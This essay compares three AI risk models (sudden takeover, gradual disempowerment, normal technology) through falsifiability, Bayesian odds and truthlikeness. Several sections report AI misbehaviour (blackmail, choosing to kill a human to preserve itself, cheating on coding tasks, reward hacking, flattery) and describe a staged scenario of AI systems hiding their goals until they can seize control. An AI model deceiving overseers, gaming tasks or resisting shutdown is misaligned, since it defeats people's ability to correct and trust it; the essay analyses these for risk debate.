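# Comparing untestable AI risk models by closeness to the truth

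## What are the competing risk models, and in what sense can they not be tested?

A risk model is an account of whether and how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leads to catastrophe. Researchers have published many over the past two decades. The models differ mostly about whether people keep control of AI systems in the long run and, if not, how they lose it. They differ much less about what AI systems will do next year. This makes them hard to compare by waiting to see which predictions come true, and for some of them the observation that would settle whether they are right is the catastrophe itself.

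One way around this would be to assume that every model is wrong somewhere and ask which is closest to the truth. Philosophers since Karl Popper have tried to define that closeness, which they call truthlikeness. It helps to know what the models claim before trying to measure it, and three from 2025 differ enough to be worth comparing.

### Three accounts of where AI leads

The bleakest model is sudden takeover, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. They argue that if any company or country builds an AI system much smarter than people, the system will kill everyone. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a network to improve its score on some objective, and nobody writes its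 motives in directly. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but also produced a taste for ice cream that nobody would have predicted. They call a mature system's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", a passage that *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes and then attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once the system is more powerful than people, it will pursue those preferences, and people will die as a side effect.

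Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it would win any fight. This distinction matters most for testing, because engineers can try out their safety ideas only in the "before" stage, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the "after" stage. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the ending but do not claim to know the route, and the extinction story in their book is one possible scenario. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's one "easy call" is that, by default, people who build superhuman AI lose control of it.

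*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could permanently lose control without an AI takeover. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly, Kulveit and colleagues argue, because these systems depend on them. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems come to do the work better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer depend on people and will lose that incentive to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

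Competition drives the process, because firms and states that insist on human oversight lose to those that don't. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. If a government supports its displaced workers with handouts, it gains economic leverage over the people who are supposed to hold it to account. Kulveit and colleagues describe two endpoints. In the milder one, "relative disempowerment", people stay rich and may get richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks toward zero. In the harsher one, "absolute disempowerment", they can no longer afford land, energy or other basics, even though the economy looks wealthy on paper.

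The third model, normal technology, comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A normal technology in their sense can still have enormous effects, and they often compare AI to electricity. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show large productivity gains, because owners first had to redesign the factories. A survey they cite found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but use was so light that it made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. So they expect transformative effects to take decades.

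They also expect people to stay in charge, through tools such as audits, monitoring, limited access rights and automatic shut-offs, and they expect a growing share of human jobs to involve controlling AI systems. In their view, an AI system that took commands absurdly literally would fail in some low-stakes job long before anyone gave it a high-stakes one. They call catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from a system that acts against its makers' intent, a "speculative" risk, because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero, though it might be possible to find out through research.

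### Three complaints behind the word "unfalsifiable"

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would rule it out. Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence. But people use "unfalsifiable" for at least three different complaints, which do not apply equally to the three models.

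The most damaging complaint about a claim is that it rules nothing out. "AI will change society in unexpected ways" is close to that, since hardly any future would contradict it. The sudden takeover model does rule something out. If someone trained a superhuman AI system with current methods, and fifty years later people were alive and could still switch it off, Yudkowsky and Soares would have been wrong. Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticise how Yudkowsky and Soares treat present-day systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour that they say a theory of "alien drives" predicts, including blackmail by the model Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT's period of flattery after an update. But they treat friendly behaviour as very weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that every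 behaviour on the list is rare and recognisably human, so the evidence fits "human drives" better. They also suspect that the theory has always been loose enough to fit any behaviour observed.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test for a different reason. Kulveit and colleagues mostly write that incremental AI progress *could* lead to permanent disempowerment, and almost no evidence can refute a claim that something could happen. Only the stronger claim, that it will happen unless people intervene, competes with the other two models.

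Of the competing models, normal technology is the one whose proponents come closest to admitting that it can't be tested. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain connects better AI systems to effects on society, with many points at which people can intervene. They accept that many readers will find this "almost tautological", and they say a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it. The core thesis is deliberately weak, but the essay around it makes claims that could much more easily be proved wrong.

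A claim can also be falsifiable in principle but untestable for now, because nothing observable before the predicted outcome would rule it out. It is fair to call the sudden takeover model untestable in this sense. If the model is right, the decisive evidence will arrive when nobody is left to use it. People can learn that it is wrong only by building the kind of AI it describes and surviving.

Whether the model is in this position depends on one of its own premises, that there is a sharp line between "before" and "after". Barnett and colleagues reject that premise, so the two sides cannot agree on how testable the model is until they settle it. Barnett and colleagues argue that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but much too weak to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground. If they are right, developers will see partial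 failures that test the theory along the way. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap, the theory will not face the most important test.

Gradual disempowerment can be partly tested now, because a slow process has measurable effects along the way. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring wages as a share of output, AI's own share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much popular culture people still produce, and the complexity of legislation. They give no thresholds or dates for these measures, and they warn that strong growth could mask disempowerment. Short of extinction, no observation at any one time could show that disempowerment is permanent, since people might later regain control.

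By contrast, a catastrophic loss of control would refute the normal technology model at once. Each year without one is consistent with the model but does not complete the test. Narayanan and Kapoor also make some predictions that could fail sooner, more than come with the other two models. They predict that AI systems will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They expect slow adoption in high-stakes uses to continue, and in the 2025 guide they say that the world of 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

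These are real commitments, though less definite than they look. The essay leaves open how much allowance to make for ordinary human failings like poor calibration. The guide adds that better AI tools may also improve how well the humans in the comparison perform. People with help from AI systems are much harder for an AI system to beat.

### When two models predict the same observations

The remaining complaint is that two models can each be falsifiable and still predict the same observations up to some date, so nothing observed before then favours one over the other. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. It can be temporary. If two forecasts of a river's height agree through Friday but differ for Saturday, we can't choose between them before Saturday, however detailed our records of the river are.

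A little probability makes this precise. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that states how much confidence a claim deserves. The prior is the probability of a claim before the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable one model makes an observation than its rival does. To compare two models after an observation, one multiplies:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

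In an invented example, someone gives sudden takeover a prior of 0.2 and normal technology a prior of 0.4, so the odds are 1 to 2. A developer then catches an AI system cheating on a coding task. If this was 90% likely under both models, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 2. If it was 90% likely under sudden takeover but 45% likely under normal technology, the ratio is 2 and the odds become even.

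This applies to the dispute over the six cases of bad behaviour. If cheating counts in favour of sudden takeover, its absence has to count against it. With the figures just used, a clean record has a probability of 0.1 on sudden takeover and 0.55 on normal technology, so it would lower the odds of sudden takeover to 1 to 11. The two effects need not be similar in size, so Yudkowsky and Soares have a defence. If the models had instead made cheating 2% and 1% likely, one instance would still double the odds, while a clean record would multiply them by 0.98/0.99 and barely change them. But Yudkowsky and Soares cannot consistently say that bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour has no bearing on it at all.

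In practice, the likelihood ratio for such incidents may be close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor note that leading AI models have already shown some deception, and they treat it as an engineering problem for developers. Both camps therefore expect to see more of it. When every available observation is equally likely under both risk models, the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Gradual disempowerment and normal technology look easier to separate. Wages falling toward zero as a share of output would favour gradual disempowerment, while people moving into jobs supervising AI systems and continuing to be paid would favour normal technology. But both models allow for decades of growth with people apparently in charge, so a few years of data might not help much in separating them.

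Some disagreements are about things we should be able to observe before any catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters behind the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, disputes among other things that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. The two groups have joined efforts to agree on indicators that might decide between their views. According to the guide, they do not yet agree on how fast AI is spreading now, though anyone could in principle measure this. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that evidence would ever resolve the difference in worldview.

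### A small example with three traits

Full-length risk models are too untidy for calculation. A simplified version describes the world by three traits, each of which is either true or false:

- S: the capability of AI systems rises abruptly.
- G: AI systems acquire and act on goals their makers did not intend.
- C: people permanently lose control.

Three yes-or-no traits give eight possible combinations. A complete model picks out exactly one of them.

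| Risk model | S | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | no | no | yes |
| Normal technology | no | no | no |

The other five combinations are also possible futures. In one, capability jumps and AI systems pursue unintended goals, but people keep control.

For sudden takeover, the texts clearly support the table on G and C, but they support S less firmly than the model's name suggests. Yudkowsky has long written about abrupt growth. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* considers the idea that AI systems could build successively smarter systems until they far surpass human ability. But the 2025 book does not depend on abrupt growth. Asked what happens if capability rises slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however quickly they grew. Paul Christiano, a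 researcher who expects a more gradual rise, made a related point in a text that he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021. He wrote that the main disagreement is not over what happens once a superintelligent system exists. S describes how AI reaches that stage, so people might observe it well before C.

The row for gradual disempowerment goes furthest beyond its source. Kulveit and colleagues say that sudden jumps and scheming AI systems are *unnecessary* for losing control, which is weaker than saying they will not occur. They write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system meets its specification. A strict reading would put "yes" under C and leave the other two cells blank, which would leave the model incomplete. *No* under both is a reasonable reading of the scenario they describe, and other researchers read it similarly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway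 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, with no single defining event caused by one of them. The same classification allows for a final "critical event" that tips a weakened society over. This is consistent with the table because S concerns how fast capability rises, and the damage can still come all at once.

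The table's three "no" answers for the normal technology model hold only with qualifications. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff", but they call sudden improvements in AI *methods* "certainly possible" and find a sudden economic effect implausible. The "no" under S is therefore right only if capability means what AI systems can do in real use. Because they acknowledge deception, the "no" under G has to mean that unintended goals never get past the engineers in a way that matters. The "no" under C is the least secure of the three because it covers all time. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a world with AI far more advanced than today's as the median outcome, but about what comes after that world they write, "We do not know."

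The table omits dates and probabilities, and under C it does not distinguish between the death of everyone and a comfortable life without influence. It also leaves out the condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about what follows *if* someone builds a superhuman system. If nobody does, the row "yes, yes, yes" is false, but their claim is not refuted. The accounts also make assumptions that have no column. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume technical progress in AI continues without interruption. Coding the 2025 book involves some guesswork because it does not set out its premises one by one. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a critical review, complains that the book does not fully explain some of them.

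The table also treats S, G and C as if each could vary separately, and Narayanan and Kapoor, at least, would object to that. They see each worldview as a set of views that support one another, and they think someone who mixes parts of two worldviews risks inconsistency. They conclude that if their own worldview is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

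## Does making no near-term predictions count against a risk model?

Critics of the sudden takeover model often count its lack of near-term predictions as evidence against it. Its defenders reply that the critics misunderstand how evidence works. Most of this debate has taken place in blog posts and forum comments, and people often use the same word for different complaints, so this section takes the arguments one at a time.

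### The case for holding it against the model

The simplest objection is that anyone who is more than 80% sure that advanced AI will kill everyone must think they understand a great deal about how AI systems work. That understanding should also let them make predictions about ordinary AI systems that other people would not have made, just as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky to look for it next month. If people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) can't make such predictions, critics conclude that they probably don't have the understanding.

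Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, make a more careful version of this objection. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory with support from existing systems. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI long before language models, did not foresee them or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. When such systems appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had been compatible with them all along. Barnett and colleagues call this closer to theology than to science. They would not say the same of belief in a flat Earth, which is false but at least starts from observations.

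The usual defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, so nobody can usefully predict whether it will. But its chance of lasting an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can confidently predict losing to it. Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* gives the example of a person running blindly toward a cliff. We may not know whether the runner will be falling in five seconds, since that depends on their speed, but this is no reason to prefer the theory that they will fly rather than fall.

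These examples work because we have plenty of evidence about what forces the outcome. Physicists have measured half-lives, and anyone can look up a chess program's past games. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI systems, and the two sides disagree about whether anything forces the outcome at all. So the defence establishes that a model can be right about an outcome without predicting much about what happens before it. That is useful, but it gives us little reason to believe this particular model.

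The examples also include intermediate predictions. Half of a large sample of those atoms will have decayed after a minute. Climate scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast the climates of 2040 and 2070, even though they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. So it seems fair to ask a takeover theorist to predict trends, such as whether more capable AI systems will hide their actions more often than less capable ones, without asking for dates.

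### Alien drives, human drives and the six examples

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six examples as evidence of alien drives. Three are blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery. In another, several AI models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that the developer Anthropic constructed. The other two are the chatbot Grok making antisemitic statements and calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. They contrast their theory with the view that it is easy to make AI systems nice.

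Barnett and colleagues think human drives explain all six better, since Hitler, for instance, was a real person. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and they ask why a superintelligent AI system with similar morals would be less acceptable than a superintelligent human. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite how strangely AI systems behave when users give them inputs designed to break their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues set this aside too, because they see no reason why future systems would work in settings where inputs are selected that way.

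A forum writer called S.K. answered the essay passage by passage. S.K. says that nobody was trying to break the system in the Grok case. An employee had reportedly instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing MechaHitler. S.K. also mentions behaviour that looks less human, such as a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals.

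I think the two sides disagree partly because they compare alien drives with different alternatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that incidents like these had a probability of 10% if AI systems were easy to make nice, 40% if they had alien drives and 60% if they had human drives. The list would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 4 to 1, which fits what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but it would also favour human drives over alien drives by 3 to 2, which fits what Barnett and colleagues say.

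Even 3 to 2 may be too high. Developers train these systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so their bad behaviour would probably look human whatever caused it. If so, the resemblance is weak evidence about which kind of drives they have.

Some readers would drop the word "alien". After Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one commenter called alien preferences a "red herring". The commenter argued that people already want different things and that a single superintelligent person would be dangerous too. S.K. similarly argues that if AI systems have human drives, keeping them safe could be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism.

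Another commenter objected that this is no longer the argument in the book and needs its own evaluation. That seems right to me. The revised claim, "AI systems will want something different from what people want", is more likely to be true than "AI systems will have alien drives", but fewer observations would count against it.

### The fund that always pays

The fullest defence of the takeover model against the charge of ignoring evidence is still Yudkowsky's dialogue about an investment fund run by a man called Bernie Bankman. Everyone who has withdrawn their money after two years has received 144% of what they put in, a return of 20% a year. The fund's spokesperson says the only empirical prediction is that the next investors will get the same, and that talk of fraud is mere theory.

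A character called the Epistemologist replies that nobody has observed Bankman's honesty either. A fraudster would also repay the early investors, to attract new ones. When two theories explain the observations equally well, we have to judge which is more probable on other grounds, including how often similar funds turn out to be honest.

The spokesperson then complains that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable because it gives no date for the collapse. The Epistemologist compares this to a disagreement between one person who thinks a coin is fair and another who thinks it always lands heads. A single tail would refute the second view, while no sequence of tosses strictly rules out the first. But that is no reason to assume that every coin we find in the street always lands heads.

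Suppose you give odds of 1 to 1,000 that the coin always lands heads. Each head doubles those odds, so after ten heads they have risen by a factor of 1,024 and are about even. One tail would have reduced them to zero. The bold theory already becomes more probable when its predictions come true, so there is no need to give it extra credit beforehand for taking the risk.

By the same arithmetic, the spokesperson's argument is stronger than the Epistemologist admits. If a fraud had a 50% chance of collapsing within two years and an honest fund had none, surviving two years would double the odds that a fund is honest. If the risk stayed the same in each two-year period, surviving ten years would multiply those odds by 32. So a good record should reassure us, and it should reassure us more if early failure was more likely under the bad theory.

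For AI, Yudkowsky's dialogue gives a reason to think early failures are unlikely to be informative. One character sketches five stages. In the first, AI systems are too simple to have plans. In the second, they make crude threats, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did, and companies train the visible signs away. In the third, systems have more coherent goals, but training can still suppress talk about them. In the fourth, they are clever enough to show people what they want to see. In the fifth, they expect to win, and they act. The character admits that this is greatly simplified. But if something like it is right, friendly behaviour is very likely for a long time under both models, so years of it would barely change the odds between them.

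This also affects how much we can learn from improvement. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and fixing problems. We would expect the same improvement if the five-stage account were true. S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its systems one version at a time and researchers miss one version's bad goals because they can no longer read its reasoning. Since the scenario is fiction, it can only show that such a sequence is conceivable.

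Barnett and colleagues offer their own analogy, in which a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, since many goals would lead someone to share food. Without specific evidence of murderous intent, though, the poisoning theory is implausible.

In both the cookie and the fund analogies, someone behaves well, and the behavior has both an innocent explanation and a sinister one. We trust the coworker and distrust the fund because of what we already knew about coworkers and about funds that pay 20% every year. If one plate of office cookies in ten million is poisoned and nine such funds in ten are frauds, the same kind of evidence should leave us relaxed about the cookies and alarmed about the fund. We need to know which case a friendly AI system resembles, and we can't learn that from either analogy.

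A reader who later reviewed the dialogue doubted that anyone argues the way the spokesperson does, and reported finding no examples from 2024. Barnett and colleagues come close when they write that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that the theory would most naturally predict such plots. But they also make arguments about how training works, which is the sort of discussion the Epistemologist asks for.

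### Is falsifiability symmetric?

Another defence of the takeover model treats falsifiability as a relation between two theories. If no observation before the catastrophe could distinguish the takeover model from its rival, then neither can be tested against the other in time. Someone who rejects the takeover model as unfalsifiable would have to reject their own view for the same reason. On this account, critics can fairly complain only that both models predict the same things until it is too late.

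One objection uses three theories about the sky. Theory X implies that the sky is green, Y implies that it isn't, and Z allows either. Looking up will refute X or Y, but it can't refute Z. So the symmetry seems to fail when one theory rules out observations that another permits.

Both sides have a point, because they use the word differently. Suppose X says the sky is certainly green, Y says it is certainly not green, and Z gives each possibility a probability of 50%. If the sky turns out to be blue, the observation favours Y over Z by 2 to 1, which is the same as disfavouring Z against Y by 2 to 1, so the comparison is symmetric in that sense. But no observation of the sky's colour can rule out Z, while every observation rules out either X or Y. Whichever of those two remains is then favoured over Z by 2 to 1.

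A claim about the future that has no deadline can be harder to refute than its opposite. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström discusses Karl Popper's standard example in a 2017 blog post. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "at least one non-white swan exists". "AI will one day cause people to lose control permanently" resembles the claim that a non-white swan exists, and "AI never will" resembles the claim that all swans are white. The pessimistic claim is therefore harder to refute under the strict definition of falsifiability.

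Years without a catastrophe can still count against a risk model. If a model gave catastrophe a 5% chance every year, ten quiet years would have a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%. The model's odds against one on which catastrophe never happens would then fall to about 60% of their earlier value. But Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what happens once somebody builds a superhuman AI system. Until then, a year without extinction is almost certain under their model too, so the odds barely change.

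### Who has to prove what

Häggström wrote his post because he thought people were misusing the swan example to decide who bears the burden of proof. He calls someone a "vulgopopperian" if, whenever they prefer one of two hypotheses, they find some asymmetry that puts all or nearly all of the burden on the other. They then take their favourite for granted until somebody conclusively disproves it.

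Häggström's examples were two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had criticised at a seminar worries about superintelligence. They disagreed with him about whether human technology could produce a superintelligent system by 2100. According to him, they treated "it can't" like "all swans are white", so that only building such a system would count against it. They dismissed everything else as showing "mere logical possibility", including Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware.

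Häggström then imagines a vulgopopperian on the other side. This person argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, something must be preventing it, perhaps a mathematical result showing that only a hopelessly long search could find a suitable design. Until somebody demonstrates such an obstacle, the person says, we should assume that superintelligence is within reach. Häggström finds both positions equally arbitrary.

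Dubhashi compared the worry to the fear that a particle collider at CERN might create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, and that nobody had done the equivalent for AI. This is a good reply to the comparison, but it doesn't establish how high the risk from AI is. His two hypotheses also address whether people can build superintelligence, but not what it would do afterwards.

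Treating hypotheses symmetrically doesn't settle the prior either, because the result depends on what we weight equally. In the small example with three traits, people permanently lose control in four of the eight combinations, so weighting the combinations equally gives losing control a prior of one half. Sudden takeover is one of the eight, so its prior is one eighth. If we instead weight the three published models equally, its prior is one third.

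Different starting views normally matter little, because enough evidence makes up for a bad prior. Suppose a sceptic gives doom odds of 1 to 9 and a believer gives it 9 to 1. If both see evidence that is 1,000 times more likely under doom, the sceptic ends up at about 111 to 1 and the believer at 9,000 to 1, so both are more than 99% sure. But if the risk model makes no near-term predictions, the likelihood ratio is 1, and after a decade of watching they will still be at 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. Their disagreement is then about whose starting view is reasonable.

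Part of that disagreement is about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution that training will not reliably produce the motives developers want. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection could act only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like learning in a human brain, where upbringing often has predictable results. For example, someone raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

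S.K. objects that teaching people to disapprove of extramarital sex has been much less reliable. Another reader, commenting in 2026 on the reposted essay by Barnett and colleagues, disputes the contrast with evolution. This reader argues that although training adjusts every number in the network, it uses a simple measure of error and a standard update rule, which would easily fit into DNA, and that developers in practice choose the measure largely on instinct and see what works. I think this is a fair objection to the claim of fine control, but it doesn't make the analogy with evolution sound, because developers can still choose the training data, an advantage natural selection lacked.

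Several of the 2026 commenters also rejected the demand for empirical evidence itself. One argued that if we can describe how a very capable system might deceive its trainers, we already have a reason to worry, even if no current system could do it. This seems correct, since an argument can raise a probability without any new observation, just as a proof can. But arguments about systems that nobody has built can go wrong in many places, and the errors are hard to find without observations.

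The burden of proof also depends on what we are trying to decide. S.K. asks us to imagine a 20% chance that superintelligence commits genocide and an 80% chance that it creates a utopia, and concludes that we should not build it until the risk is negligible. Someone could accept that conclusion while thinking that Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong. Barnett and colleagues aim much of their criticism at the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but refuting that claim would not be enough to justify building superintelligence.

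### Two reasons to start from a low prior

Critics sometimes argue that we can set a low prior without examining the details, because many past predictions of the end of the world have failed. A commenter on Häggström's post said that the fear of superintelligence strongly resembled religious belief. If we treated 100 failed prophecies as 100 trials, a standard rule of thumb, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), would give the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true.

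But that is sensible only if the new case belongs with the old ones. Yudkowsky's dialogue sets two conditions for this kind of reasoning. There must be only one defensible group of past cases to compare with, and the new case must resemble them as closely as they resemble one another. AI meets neither condition. We could group it with failed prophecies, or with cars and planes, which engineers made safer by trial and error. One of the 2026 commenters would group it with the rise of *Homo sapiens*, whose intelligence let it do great harm to other species. Each group suggests a very different prior. The same conditions count equally against taking a prior for AI from the history of Ponzi schemes.

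Failed prophecies are better evidence about how reliable prophets are than about how likely the prophesied events are. If a fire alarm goes off at random, we should ignore it and return to our earlier estimate of the chance of a fire, not lower that estimate. Similarly, the record of failed prophecies is a good reason to give little weight to Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but it can't show that their conclusion is improbable. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of such predictions compiled by living people will contain only failures, however dangerous the past was.

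The other argument for a low prior is that we should distrust theories that seem designed to avoid tests. Fortune-tellers, for example, tend to avoid saying anything that could clearly turn out wrong. Suppose people have shaped half of all alarming theories, knowingly or not, to escape refutation, and that 90% of those theories make no early predictions, compared with 30% of the others. Then a theory with no early predictions has a 75% chance of being one of the shaped ones. With numbers like these, we should discount its author's confidence quite heavily. We should discount the theory itself less, because the author's motives don't affect what AI systems will do.

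The lack of predictions sometimes also has an innocent reason. Someone who accuses Bankman of fraud can't say when the fund will collapse, because Bankman is hiding the accounts. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that a capable system with hostile goals would likewise hide those goals. This explanation is more convincing if they gave it before friendly chatbots appeared than if they added it afterwards, so the complaint by Barnett and colleagues about the theory's history matters.

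Some people credit MIRI with having predicted how today's systems would misbehave, for instance by "reward hacking" (scoring well on a task without doing what the designers wanted). A 2026 commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that researchers knew about this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This is a good reason not to treat reward hacking as a special insight of MIRI's. Whether reward hacking supports the takeover model is a separate question, which depends on how likely reward hacking was under that model and under its rivals.

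Commenters in the same discussion also raised financial incentives. One found it hard to trust the founders of a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and would probably lose its funding if he decided that the risk was very low. Barnett wrote that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does, but that he formed them before starting the company, citing hundreds of sceptical posts and comments from 2023 onward. Yudkowsky wrote that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s, and could probably do so again without losing his job. This matters little to readers who can assess the arguments directly, but most have to rely partly on trust.

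If we penalise theories for avoiding tests, we also have to penalise the rivals of sudden takeover, because their core claims are hard to refute too. These weaknesses are not equally bad, and Narayanan and Kapoor make some riskier predictions alongside their core thesis. But to the extent that all three models deserve the same penalty, applying it leaves the odds between them unchanged, just as cutting each prior in half would.

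## Why rank false models by closeness to the truth, and why did Popper's definition fail?

Even if no evidence can yet change the odds between the three risk models, we can still ask how close each one is to the truth. Each covers so much that it is probably wrong somewhere, but some mistakes are worse than others. If a candidate wins 53% of the vote, a forecast of 52% is wrong, but much less wrong than a forecast of 90%. A measure of truthlikeness is supposed to compare whole theories in this way.

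### Why not just use probability?

The obvious alternative is to ask which model is most probable. The trouble is that a model becomes less probable as it becomes more detailed. For any two claims X and Y,

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

The last factor is never more than 1, so adding Y to X can lower the probability but never raise it.

In one invented scenario, a company in Texas finishes training an AI system in March 2031 that is better than people at research. The system hides its goals for seven months and then copies itself to 40,000 rented servers. By 2034 people have permanently lost control. Suppose the full scenario has twenty details like these, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The probability that the whole scenario is right is then 0.8^20, or about 1%. With a few hundred details, it would almost certainly be wrong somewhere. The statement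 "anything may happen", by contrast, has a probability of 1.

Suppose the company turns out to be in Oregon, the year is 2032, the system waits five months and people lose control in 2035. The scenario was wrong about nearly every detail. But anyone who had planned around it would have been far better prepared than someone who had planned around a scenario in which AI progress stopped in 2028, and better prepared than someone who had only the true statement that anything may happen.

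The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives a simpler example. The solar system has 8 planets. "There are 9" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "there are 9 billion". Among true answers, "between 7 and 9" is closer to the whole truth than "0 or more". A false answer can arguably be closer to the truth than a true one, since "the number is 9" gives a better idea of how many planets there are than the true answer "the number is either less than 9 or greater than 9".

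According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, people confuse a claim's probability with its closeness to the truth because seeming true sounds a lot like being similar to the truth. A claim's probability depends on our evidence, while its closeness to the truth depends only on the claim and the facts. A less probable claim can even be closer to the truth. For example, the complete truth about a question is the answer closest to the truth, but it is also the least probable of the true answers because it goes furthest beyond our evidence.

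Truthlikeness is also different from vagueness. If Alan is 179 cm tall, "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is precise and clearly false, but very close to the truth. Truthlikeness is still an active subject, and *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) makes the same distinction, that a numerical claim can be partly right without being vague.

Even someone who cares only about whether people lose control sometimes needs the other details of each model. For some decisions, they can estimate the probability of that outcome and ignore the rest. But to choose between precautions, they need to know how control would be lost. People lose control in both sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment, but the two call for different precautions. Refusing to build a superhuman system would prevent a sudden takeover, but might do little about firms and governments that already run on weaker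 systems.

### What Popper was trying to do

Healy's *On Popper on Truth* quotes Popper writing in 1934 that the logic of science could avoid the concepts "true" and "false". By the 1960s, Popper was calling science a search for truth. He was influenced partly by the logician Alfred Tarski, whose account of truth he used as the pattern for his own account of truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth.

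Once he had made truth the aim, he had a problem. He held three views that are hard to combine:

- Science aims at the truth.
- Its theories are probably false, and other false theories will replace them.
- Science makes progress.

If every theory is false and all false theories are equally far from the truth, replacing one with another achieves nothing. The three views fit together only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others.

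Popper could not rank theories by probability instead of closeness to the truth, because he thought scientists should prefer bold theories, which rule out a lot and are therefore improbable. A scientist who wanted only high probability could get it by claiming as little as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his hostility to probability "largely unjustified", but credits him with seeing clearly that probability differs from truthlikeness.

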